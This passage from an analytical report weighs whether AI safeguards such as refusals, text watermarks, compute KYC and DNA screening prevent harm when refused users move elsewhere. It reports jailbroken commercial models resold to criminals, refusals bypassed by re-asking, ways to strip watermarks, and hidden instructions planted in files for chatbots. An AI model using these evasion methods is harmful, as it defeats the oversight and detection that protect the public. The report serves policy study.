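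OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID's text watermark. Outsiders can't easily check such a comparison. Nemecek and colleagues point out that there is no common test for how well a watermark survives editing, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for robust marks without setting a minimum. A company with a weak watermark can therefore get the same credit as one with a strong watermark. If rivals follow a first mover by adopting weak watermarks, more AI output will be watermarked, but the public will get little of the benefit.

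### Refusals and what novices can do with AI

A refusal protects people only if the answer would have helped someone do harm. Researchers can estimate whether it would have helped by giving some people access to AI models and comparing them with people without access.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

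Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But people in both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and reagents.

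Too few people finished for the main comparison to rule out a large effect, so Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This gives a rough upper limit on how much refusals could help. If everyone who attempted such a task would otherwise have used AI, perfect refusals by every company would have cut successes by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 62%.

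The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since. The result is good evidence that refusals prevented little harm by novices in the laboratory at that time, but weak evidence about how much harm they prevent now.

A second trial, summarised by Scale Labs, found a much larger effect on tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices who could work with several AI models over long sessions consistently did better than people limited to internet searches, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The models' refusals didn't appear to make much difference.

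The two trials give different reasons to expect only modest benefits from refusals. In the laboratory trial, the models had little useful help to withhold, because reading good instructions doesn't teach anyone to handle cells. In the computer trial, the models could help a lot and mostly failed to refuse. If newer models also become good at guiding practical work, refusals could prevent more harm, but only if companies make them more reliable.

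*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts can turn AI's help into results sooner and the danger should therefore appear among them first. That seems right for the most serious weapons. It is also a problem for refusal policies, because an expert's request often looks the same whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that refuses it also turns away honest scientists. A trial with experts would have to measure both how much refusals slow dangerous work and how much they obstruct useful work.

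### Identity checks by cloud companies

In a comparable test of cloud companies, researchers with official permission would try to rent a large amount of computing power for a front company and count how many sellers agreed. Much of the evidence on these checks consists instead of proposals, such as Egan and Heim's, for what a seller should ask, and vendors' descriptions of which accounts they verify and what logs they keep. Neither shows how often a well-prepared impostor gets through.

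The DNA purchases are a partial substitute, because the buyer in that test used a false identity. But a DNA order can be small and routine, while a customer who wants to train a leading AI model spends many millions of dollars, so a cloud company can afford to investigate that customer for days. Its identity checks could therefore be far better than the DNA suppliers' checks were in 2023, although the customer can also afford a better disguise.

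A test would have to measure both how often secret training projects trigger an investigation and how often investigations unmask false customers. Suppose that sellers unmask 90% of the false customers they investigate, but that half of all secret training projects are split into pieces too small to trigger an investigation. Checks by every seller would then stop 45% of the projects. Stricter identity checks could raise this to 50% at most, while sharing usage records between sellers could raise it to 90%. A test that sent each seller a single large order would measure only how often investigations succeed and, in this example, would make the system look twice as effective as it is.

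### Which safeguards would hold if everyone used them

DNA screening has the clearest path to working well under broad adoption. If companies as a whole matched the 97% that the repaired software achieved, the company in the opening example would need to raise the chance of adoption by 2.7 percentage points, barely more than with a perfect safeguard. Suppliers can improve on the main weakness in the 2023 test, which was that they accepted a customer who should have raised questions. People who own a benchtop synthesizer or can make DNA themselves would still get around screening.

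A supplier whose screening is as poor as most companies' was in that test should fix it before recruiting others.

Watermarks would work well on long, unedited text but would keep missing text from people trying to avoid detection. Broader adoption can't fix this, because someone who edits the text doesn't need a model without a watermark. With a detection rate of 17%, the example company would need to raise the chance of broad adoption by 33 percentage points to break even. The case for going first with a watermark is therefore much better if the aim is to track ordinary AI use than if it is to catch deception.

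Once an open-weight model had the same ability, people could use it to get around another model's refusals. Until then, refusals could be valuable for a task where AI makes a large difference and the model reliably declines to help. The laboratory trial found no clear sign in 2025 that AI made a large difference, and the computer-based trial casts doubt on whether models reliably decline. How well identity checks on buyers of computing power work depends heavily on whether sellers share their records, so a seller that goes first and offers to share its own could contribute more than one that only asks its customers for better documents.

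## Where refused customers go

A safeguard that catches nearly every bad request still prevents little harm if the people it refuses get the same help elsewhere. In the earlier example, a company could justify going first even if no rival ever copied it, as long as the displacement rate was below 83%.

AI companies publish accounts of people they have banned, which give a fair idea of where such people go but not how many go there. Economists and criminologists have measured displacement in other markets, and their estimates range from almost no one moving elsewhere to nearly everyone doing so.

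### What banned AI users do next

An AI company's investigators can read what a user typed before the ban, including any plans involving other tools. After the ban, they see little of what the user does, so they can't tell whether someone gave up or switched to another model. The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the cases the company considers most notable and novel, which are unlikely to include people who gave up after one refusal.

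In the cases that OpenAI had uncovered by October 2025, users typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A Russia-based group used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. A cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine a plan to automate phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) with DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted a group that Anthropic had recently exposed.

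A group may use several models for reasons other than refusals, though. If it wants a video, it needs a video model whether or not ChatGPT refuses anything. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi is a clearer case of displacement, because ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign and the operators went ahead without it.

Some banned users return to the company that banned them. OpenAI described the Russian group with the video prompts as a repeat offender. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes professional software that automatically registers new accounts, exploits free trials and replaces lost accounts, giving attackers anonymous access to the best commercial models. A few months earlier, Google had found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models that its makers had jailbroken. Other attackers steal access.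 In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A first mover can do more about these users than about those who leave for DeepSeek. It can check identities, limit free trials and look for stolen keys without help from its rivals. Attackers take trouble to get back in, which suggests that they don't think open-weight models are as good. But they may use stolen access because it is cheap, or because it is the only way to use a model in a country that its developer doesn't serve.

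Users may also move to a weaker model from the same company. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points out that the top models have safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for attacks, so attackers may have settled for the others. They may also have had little chance to use the top models, since Fable 5 came out only in June 2026. If the safeguards were the reason, a company that protects only its newest model shifts some of the misuse to its weaker models.

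In the most recent official account, dated 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to commercial models without permission. The hacking software, originally built for security testing, directs a model through an attack step by step.

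This confirms that attackers use both routes, but the NCSC did not say how many use each, or whether any had first tried a model that refused. Some may have chosen an open model for its price and never been refused. The tools gave attackers speed, scale and persistence, but the agency judged that they provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It also judged that good security practice would stop nearly everything it had seen.

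AI companies could better estimate the displacement rate by comparing lists of banned users. If one company bans 1,000 people and its rivals recognise 150 of them within three months, the rate is at least 15%. The other 850 may have given up, hidden their identity better or started running an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody can count them. Even full cooperation between the companies would therefore give only a lower limit.

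### How much worse the substitute is

A refused user who moves to an open-weight model is limited to that model's capabilities. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed models, which are available only through their developers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks requiring different levels of skill and had them attack simulated computer networks.

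| Measured by | What they compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | A broad index of ability | 93 days; 177 days for the best US open-weight model |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in January to September 2025 |

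The 93-day gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since because no open-weight model has overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

If these gaps persist and every closed model refuses, refused customers would stay roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI treats this delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use those models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities, so a refusal is worth more if somebody uses the time. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

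Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but that either kind is adequate for work that takes less than eight hours. A refused customer who wants a hundred convincing scam emails can therefore switch to an open-weight model without getting worse results.

On the hardest tasks, a substitute that is a few months behind can lack a dangerous skill altogether. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its parameters came out. They gave it 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that ran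 the attacker's own code, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

Kimi K3 came closer in a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder.

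The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, which an ordinary user can't do. A refused user is choosing between the open-weight model and a closed model that declines to help. Kimi K3 did not decline, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, also helped develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models did. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again.

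Refused customers may even save money by switching models. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, running the largest open-weight models privately takes far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than 40 times the memory of a computer with 32 gigabytes. Most people would have to use a smaller model, pay a company that hosts the large one or rent the machines. Hosting companies can watch for misuse, and identity checks on buyers of computing power could stop some of the refused customers.

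### An open-weight developer that cut its own model's hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make the substitute less dangerous. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both before releasing the model and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

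Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cut. For each task, the model got a short hint, along with the source code and a finished copy of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The targets included the Linux kernel with its usual protections switched on. The version trained without the cut solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

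The cut lowered the model's score much less than the rest of the training raised it. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% on the test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cut, the new training would have added 57.5 percentage points. The cut removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. That doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often choose between several flaws. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with two flaws to try would succeed with at least one of them 96% of the time.

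Removing training data probably lasts longer than training a model to refuse, because a user who wants to restore the skill has to supply the missing material. But many people have that material because it is also used to teach defence. Maier points out that outsiders can't check the result because the test is Moonshot's own.

Moonshot's stated principle is that open-weight models shouldn't extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It argues that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. But those closed models are also the most likely to refuse an attacker or close their account, so a model that scores lower in laboratory tests can still be the best one a refused user can get.

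Even a small reduction at the place where refused users go can help the company that refused them. Let *k* be the harm that a displaced customer does with the substitute, as a share of the harm the customer would have done with the original. The direct benefit of going first becomes

$$s(1-dk)h$$

In the earlier example, 90% of refused customers moved and did as much harm as before, so the company prevented 3 units of harm at a cost of 5. Suppose instead that the substitute helps them only about 90% as much (81.0/90.5). The company then prevents 5.8 units, which exceeds the cost even if nobody copies it. This assumes that harm is proportional to the test score, which favors Moonshot because an attacker who fails to exploit one flaw can try another. The extra benefit would also disappear once another developer published an equally good model without the cut.

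### Cigarettes after CVS stopped selling them

The US pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all its roughly 7,700 stores in September 2014. In a 2017 study, *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing*, Polinski and colleagues tracked households' recorded purchases before and after the change. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that had bought them elsewhere.

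That figure makes the effect look larger than it was, because most smokers in both groups kept buying. If 10% of the other smokers stopped, then 13.8% of the CVS customers did. This means CVS's decision stopped about 4% of the customers who would otherwise have kept buying, so the displacement rate was 96%. If 30% of the other smokers stopped, the displacement rate was 84%.

A comparison between states gives a lower rate. CVS reported in 2015 that cigarette sales at all kinds of shops fell by an extra 1%, or 95 million packs over eight months, in states where it had a large share of the pharmacy market, compared with states where it had no stores. CVS had expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales to tobacco customers. At $6 a pack, that is at most 222 million packs in eight months. If 95 million of those packs were not bought anywhere, at most 57% of the 222 million were bought at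 other shops instead.

This is hard to believe, because almost every petrol station sells cigarettes. A 1% difference between groups of states could come from a tax rise or a local campaign against smoking, so the household figures are probably the better guide. Several of the 2017 study's authors worked for CVS, and its data covered purchases rather than smoking.

### Coal companies and payday lenders after their banks withdrew

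Many banks have promised to stop lending to coal companies. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallée compared coal companies whose usual lenders had adopted strict policies with companies whose lenders had not. The first group ended up with less total debt, so other lenders had not fully replaced the lost financing. These companies were also more likely to close coal-fired power plants.

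Borrowers have trouble replacing a bank that knows their business, particularly when they need a large loan and several banks withdraw at about the same time. The main problem with the evidence is that banks adopt policies against coal lending where coal already has poor prospects. Green and Vallée compared similar companies to reduce this problem, but the policies were not randomly assigned.

From 2013, in Operation Choke Point, the US Department of Justice pressed banks to drop payday lenders and other businesses it associated with fraud. Sachdeva and colleagues found in *Defunding Controversial Industries* that the targeted banks did cut their lending to these businesses, but most of the businesses then borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and neither their total debt nor their investment fell noticeably. So the coal lenders' success doesn't mean that a bank can usually cut off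 a customer's credit by withdrawing.

### Factories in countries with a carbon price

Economists define the carbon leakage rate as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14, the rate is 14%. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review covered 25 studies, most of them based on computer models of the world economy. Estimates typically lay between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the models included a charge on the carbon in imported goods, the average fell to 6%.

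Part of this leakage occurs because world prices fall when some countries burn less coal and oil, which leads other countries to burn more. The share of production that moves is therefore lower than the leakage rate suggests. This price effect has no obvious counterpart when an AI company or DNA supplier goes first.

Studies of what happened after the European Union introduced its carbon market found even less leakage. In 2019 Naegele and Zaklan compared trade flows in European manufacturing before and after the market began and found no evidence of leakage. But carbon prices were low in the years they studied, and the EU gave many exposed factories free permits. The result may not hold at a price high enough to make factories move.

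Different assumptions can also produce much higher estimates. In a 2005 model by Babiker, energy-intensive industries could relocate easily and sell nearly identical goods from anywhere. Leakage reached 130% in one case, so climate action by some countries raised the world's emissions. For a safeguard, the equivalent is a refused customer who moves to a supplier that gives more help than the first one would have.

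### Crime after a place becomes harder to rob

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for whether crime had moved to other places, times, targets or methods. It had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime had also fallen where the measures didn't apply, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended.

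The 26% is how often researchers saw any displacement, not a displacement rate. Thirteen studies come closer to giving a rate because they measured both the fall in crime inside a protected area and the change around it. When crime moved to the surroundings, the increase there tended to be smaller than the fall inside, so the measures usually reduced crime overall.

Researchers can miss displacement, because a burglar may move outside the area they study or switch to a crime they don't count. The review also covered mostly ordinary offences, such as burglary and car theft, and many such offenders take an easy opportunity and don't look far for another. It is therefore a poor guide to how someone who has spent months planning an attack would behave.

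Even ordinary crime can shift to unprotected targets when a safeguard covers only some of them. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and thefts fell and stayed down. Britain required them from 1971, but only on new cars, and thieves took fewer new cars and more older ones.

### Why the rates differ so much

Displacement was easy for the CVS customers because they knew where else to go, many shops sold the identical product, and nicotine is addictive. To move production, a cement company has to build another works abroad, which is very expensive, and a coal company has to persuade a bank that doesn't know it to lend to it. The payday lenders were as determined as the coal companies but had more banks to choose from.

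| Measured case | Where the displaced customer stood | Closest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes at CVS | The same product around the corner | Refusal of a task that an open-weight model can do |
| Payday lenders | Many banks with similar terms | KYC checks by one cloud company |
| Coal companies | Several lenders leaving together; large loans hard to replace | KYC checks by most of the largest cloud companies |
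| Factories facing a carbon price | High cost of moving, for a modest saving | A national rule on DNA screening or KYC |
| Burglary and car theft | Other targets available, but limited effort to find them | DNA screening of unskilled buyers |

A refusal policy moves to a different row of the table as other models improve. Once an open-weight model has the same skill, a refused user can turn to it, just as CVS customers could buy cigarettes at other shops after CVS stopped selling them. The same can happen with governments, since a defence ministry that one AI company turns away can sign with another once that company's model is good enough.

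People who want to avoid a text watermark can find an unmarked model as easily as the smokers found another shop, but only some users, such as students who pass off a chatbot's essay as their own, have a reason to look for one. Even if few users of a watermarked model switch overall, a large share of the people the watermark is meant to catch could still do so.

Like smokers, DNA buyers can choose from many suppliers, but each attempt to buy may lead to a report to the police. That risk is more likely to deter an unskilled buyer than one who knows a lax supplier.

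For this reason, a first mover can badly misjudge its displacement rate if it counts people rather than the harm they would cause. Suppose that 80% of the people it refuses are casual wrongdoers, a fifth of whom go elsewhere, and that the other 20% are determined and all go elsewhere. Counted by people, the displacement rate is 36%, well below the earlier limit of 83%. But if the determined group would cause 90% of the harm, 92% of the harm moves elsewhere, which is above the limit, so the company would need rivals to follow it.

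## Text watermarking: what users said and what companies did

A first mover can also lose honest customers who dislike the safeguard. In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users to find out how many it might lose over a text watermark, the hidden pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its own model's writing. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. Willison (2024) quotes both figures from the Wall Street Journal.

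The general public was keener than users, supporting an AI detection tool by four to one in another survey that OpenAI commissioned that month, which polled people around the world. A detector helps anyone who reads a suspicious text, but the risk of being accused falls on ChatGPT users, whose subscriptions fund the product.

"Using it less" could mean anything from cutting back slightly to quitting. ChatGPT would lose about 3% of its use if each of those users cut back by a tenth, and nearly 30% if they all left. Respondents also don't have to act on their answers, and the question draws their attention to watermarking, which they might never have noticed.

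### The tool OpenAI kept back

The watermark had been ready for about a year by August 2024, according to the Journal's report, and one insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the report, which describes employees as wavering between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

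In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. It wrote in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had prioritized pictures and sound. It also described weaknesses in the text watermark, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. The watermark remained detectable after local changes, but a user could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would affect some groups more than others.

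These were real problems, but they can't be the whole explanation. Rewording or translation also removes most of the watermark that OpenAI announced for the EU in October 2026, yet OpenAI went ahead once a law required it. The fear of losing users probably influenced the company in 2023 and 2024, though nobody outside it can say how much.

### The argument against marking alone

Willison argues that when several companies sell good models, a watermark is both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat will choose a model without one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues much the same in The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go*. For example, if search engines ranked AI text lower, marketers who write pages to attract search traffic would avoid a model that marked its output. Ng thinks that only a company with a near-monopoly could add a watermark without losing much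 of its market. He also doubts that a national law would help, because suppliers in other countries would have a reason to ignore it.

The argument combines two claims about different people. If only one company watermarks its text, the watermark is ineffective if users who want to pass off AI text as their own switch to a competitor, and it puts the company at a disadvantage if many paying customers switch. A company could lose all its cheating users but hardly any revenue, or lose many honest customers while the cheating users stay and reword their essays. OpenAI's survey is evidence only about the disadvantage, since it doesn't show whether the nearly 30% wanted to pass off AI text as their own.

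In *Position*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the slow adoption of text watermarks to poor incentives. Besides the loss of customers, they describe a dilemma over who can use the detector. If anyone can, attackers can probe it to learn how to remove or forge the mark. If only approved organisations can, somebody has to pay to vet them, and choosing them raises questions of fairness and antitrust law. A third problem is that a mark doesn't reflect the work a person put into a text, which disadvantages non-native speakers who use AI to polish their English.

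Liu and colleagues propose uses of watermarking in which whoever takes on the burden also benefits. For example, a developer that only wants to keep its own output out of its training data need not give anyone else the detector. A university could have a supplier mark summaries of restricted documents so that it can trace leaks. Conference organisers could hide an instruction in the papers they send out for review. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot, the resulting review would contain a pattern the organisers could recognise.

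That last method avoids the problem of going first, because no AI company has to adopt anything. But it catches only reviewers who upload the document without noticing the hidden text. It also works only if models follow instructions hidden in a file, and developers try to prevent that for security reasons.

Susser and colleagues expect less resistance to watermarks that measure only overall AI use than to checks on individuals. A freelancer has little to fear from an estimate that 40% of an archive is machine-written. But Susser and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies will have little motive to produce even aggregate evidence that their tools contributed to a problem. Nemecek and colleagues expect companies to settle for minimal or symbolic watermarking as long as there are no enforceable standards.

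### What the companies did in 2026

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Signing is voluntary (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but the code describes a way to meet a legal duty in the EU's AI Act. That duty took effect on 2 August, although companies had until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

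About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the section for companies that provide AI systems. The makers of Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are not on the list. The legal duty applies to any provider that serves the EU market, whether or not it has signed.

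Anthropic disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text in the second week of August, in an update to a help page. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took the quiet announcement as a sign that Anthropic was complying with the law rather than introducing a feature, and noted that users can't turn the watermark off. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would mark text worldwide because it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region, and that it would keep looking at other approaches.

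OpenAI moved more slowly on text. It had added watermarks to images in May and to audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Information Age reported in August that OpenAI planned to extend these measures to text but had not said how or when. On 5 October, OpenAI announced that eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, would start receiving watermarked text "over the coming weeks". Developers anywhere who build on certain OpenAI models can switch the watermark on, but it is off by default. According to Rijo, OpenAI said that the regional launch would give it room to learn from real-world use and that it planned to publish the technology as open source.

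The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The day before the deadline, Jonniaux (2026) told French readers in the headline of *AI Act* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce.

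A legal duty to mark text does not guarantee that all text is marked. In August, Anthropic promised watermarks for new models and said it was working on the older ones. By 3 December, it listed 19 models that mark their text, including several released well before the law took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, so a developer who objects to the mark may be able to avoid it while still using Claude.

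OpenAI announced a watermarking plan in October but didn't name the models or the conditions that make a user's text eligible, so the announcement doesn't show how much ChatGPT text in the EU carries a watermark. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

| | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) |
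|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty when it started or announced | None | EU AI Act | EU AI Act |
| Start | 2024 | New models from August 2026, older ones by early December | Announced on 5 October 2026 for the following weeks |
| Where the watermark applies | Gemini's web and mobile versions, as of 2025 | Worldwide | The EU |
| Developers who build on the models | Not among the uses that Liu and colleagues listed in 2025 | On for all supported models | Off unless the developer switches it on |

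### How many customers left

Within days of Anthropic announcing its watermark plan, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had a subscription that costs at least $100 a month, worried that a mark would remain on original writing that Claude had only translated or checked for spelling. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, feared that clients might question who owned marked code or invoke penalty clauses in their contracts.

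The worry is more justified for a translation, where Claude chooses every word, than for a spelling check, which may change too few words to leave a detectable mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised the same concern about press offices that use Claude to tidy up releases written by people. Other critics claimed that watermarks make writing worse, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected this claim.

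Most of the people who complained wanted to avoid a false or awkward label on professional work, whereas Willison and Ng had in mind people who wanted to cheat on essays. A company could keep some of those who complained by limiting what a detected mark can be used for, but this wouldn't help it keep users who want to cheat.

Several had other reasons to leave. Stevan Bogosavljević, an engineer in Montenegro, had cancelled in July over the quality of the service and limited access to the best models, and the watermark only confirmed his decision. Santiago Rivera Martínez, who runs a software agency, worried about depending on one supplier. Villarroya was moving to the code editor Cursor and to Grok, and Rajtmajer had started looking at Chinese models.

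Dozens of cancellations is a tiny number for a company that had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, in addition to its individual subscribers. If 60 people posted about cancelling over the watermark, and only one in a hundred of those who cancelled for that reason posted about it, 6,000 would have cancelled, equal to 2% of the number of business customers alone. That is far below the survey's 30%, but the survey asked about using ChatGPT less, and a count of cancellations leaves out people who use Claude less without cancelling.

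Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. Only Anthropic has the full count, so its statement is better evidence than posts on X, although the company has a commercial interest in reassuring people. The larger weakness is that the statement covered less than a week, and a business with an annual contract might not leave until renewal.

Most Claude text probably had no watermark at that point either. Anthropic's 14 August explanation was about future models, and the company expected to add the watermark to older ones over the following months. Customers were reacting to an announcement, and those who disliked the watermark could stay with an older model for a while. Any losses from the watermark itself would have come later and more gradually.

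Revenue figures can't show whether the watermark drove customers away. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 since Fable 5 came out in June, and customers who came for a better model would hide the loss of others who left over the watermark. A fall in revenue could also have many other causes.

OpenAI is in a better position to measure the loss, because it chose to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU. If use grew by 8% outside the EU over a few months and by 6% inside it, the watermark could account for the two-point difference, as long as nothing else affected the regions differently. The share of developers who switch the watermark on would also be informative, although many people never change a default setting. But comparing regions would measure the loss in a market where rivals have to mark their text too, whereas in 2023 OpenAI asked about a rival that didn't.

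### Moving early with and without a guarantee

Anthropic knew in August that its main competitors had the same duty in Europe and had signed the same code, so its experience there tests moving a few months before rivals that have to follow. The demonstration effect *q* is close to zero because those rivals would follow anyway. The loss *c* should also be small, since a rival with unmarked text can attract customers only until it has to comply. If Anthropic lost few customers, that is weak evidence about what OpenAI would have lost in 2023.

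The law has also done better than Ng expected. The largest American developers signed up to it rather than leave their text unmarked in Europe. Liu and colleagues argued that regulation alone would not lead to wide adoption, and they still saw competition as a main barrier when they published the final version of their paper in July 2026. Three months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to marking text. However, anyone can still run an open-weight model without a watermark, and it is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the law.

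Google had no such guarantee when it began marking Gemini's text in 2024. Liu and colleagues found in late 2025 that Gemini was still the only deployment, so no large rival had followed in well over a year. OpenAI already had a working watermark, so it wasn't waiting for proof that the technology was possible. This is one case, but it suggests that Google's example did little by itself to persuade competitors.

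Google's experience is also a poor guide to how many customers a lone adopter loses. The ratings in its Gemini trial measured whether users found an answer useful, not whether they minded a watermark. Professional programmers probably make up a smaller share of users on Gemini's web and mobile versions than on Claude, and programmers were prominent among those who complained about Claude. Google may also gain more than most companies from recognising AI text, because it runs a search engine.

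Google contributed a tested method and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, released open-source versions that other developers can use. When the law required a watermark, Anthropic had a method ready to adapt and could cite Google's trial to reassure users about quality. According to InfoQ, Claude's watermark adds no delay and does not change prices. Google's early start thus made it easier for Anthropic to comply, though it had not led Anthropic to act sooner.

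Anthropic went further than the law required outside Europe, but said it did so only because it couldn't limit the watermark to Europe. Because the company presented the choice as a technical necessity, rivals could learn little from it. Similarly, followers in laboratory experiments gave less when their leaders hadn't volunteered.

In October, OpenAI decided to keep its text watermark off by default outside Europe, even though Google and Anthropic were already marking text. This is the clearest sign that the market outside Europe has not reached a tipping point. OpenAI may have feared losing customers, or it may have judged the technology too immature, as it said. Abu-Fadel notes that the company has not said whether the watermark will ever be on by default worldwide.

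OpenAI's example could even reduce watermark coverage. If its regional watermark works, competitors will see that they can comply in Europe without marking text elsewhere. Anthropic is still looking for a way to limit its watermark by region, and its customers outside Europe can already switch to a version of ChatGPT without one.

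## DNA suppliers that screened before the law required it

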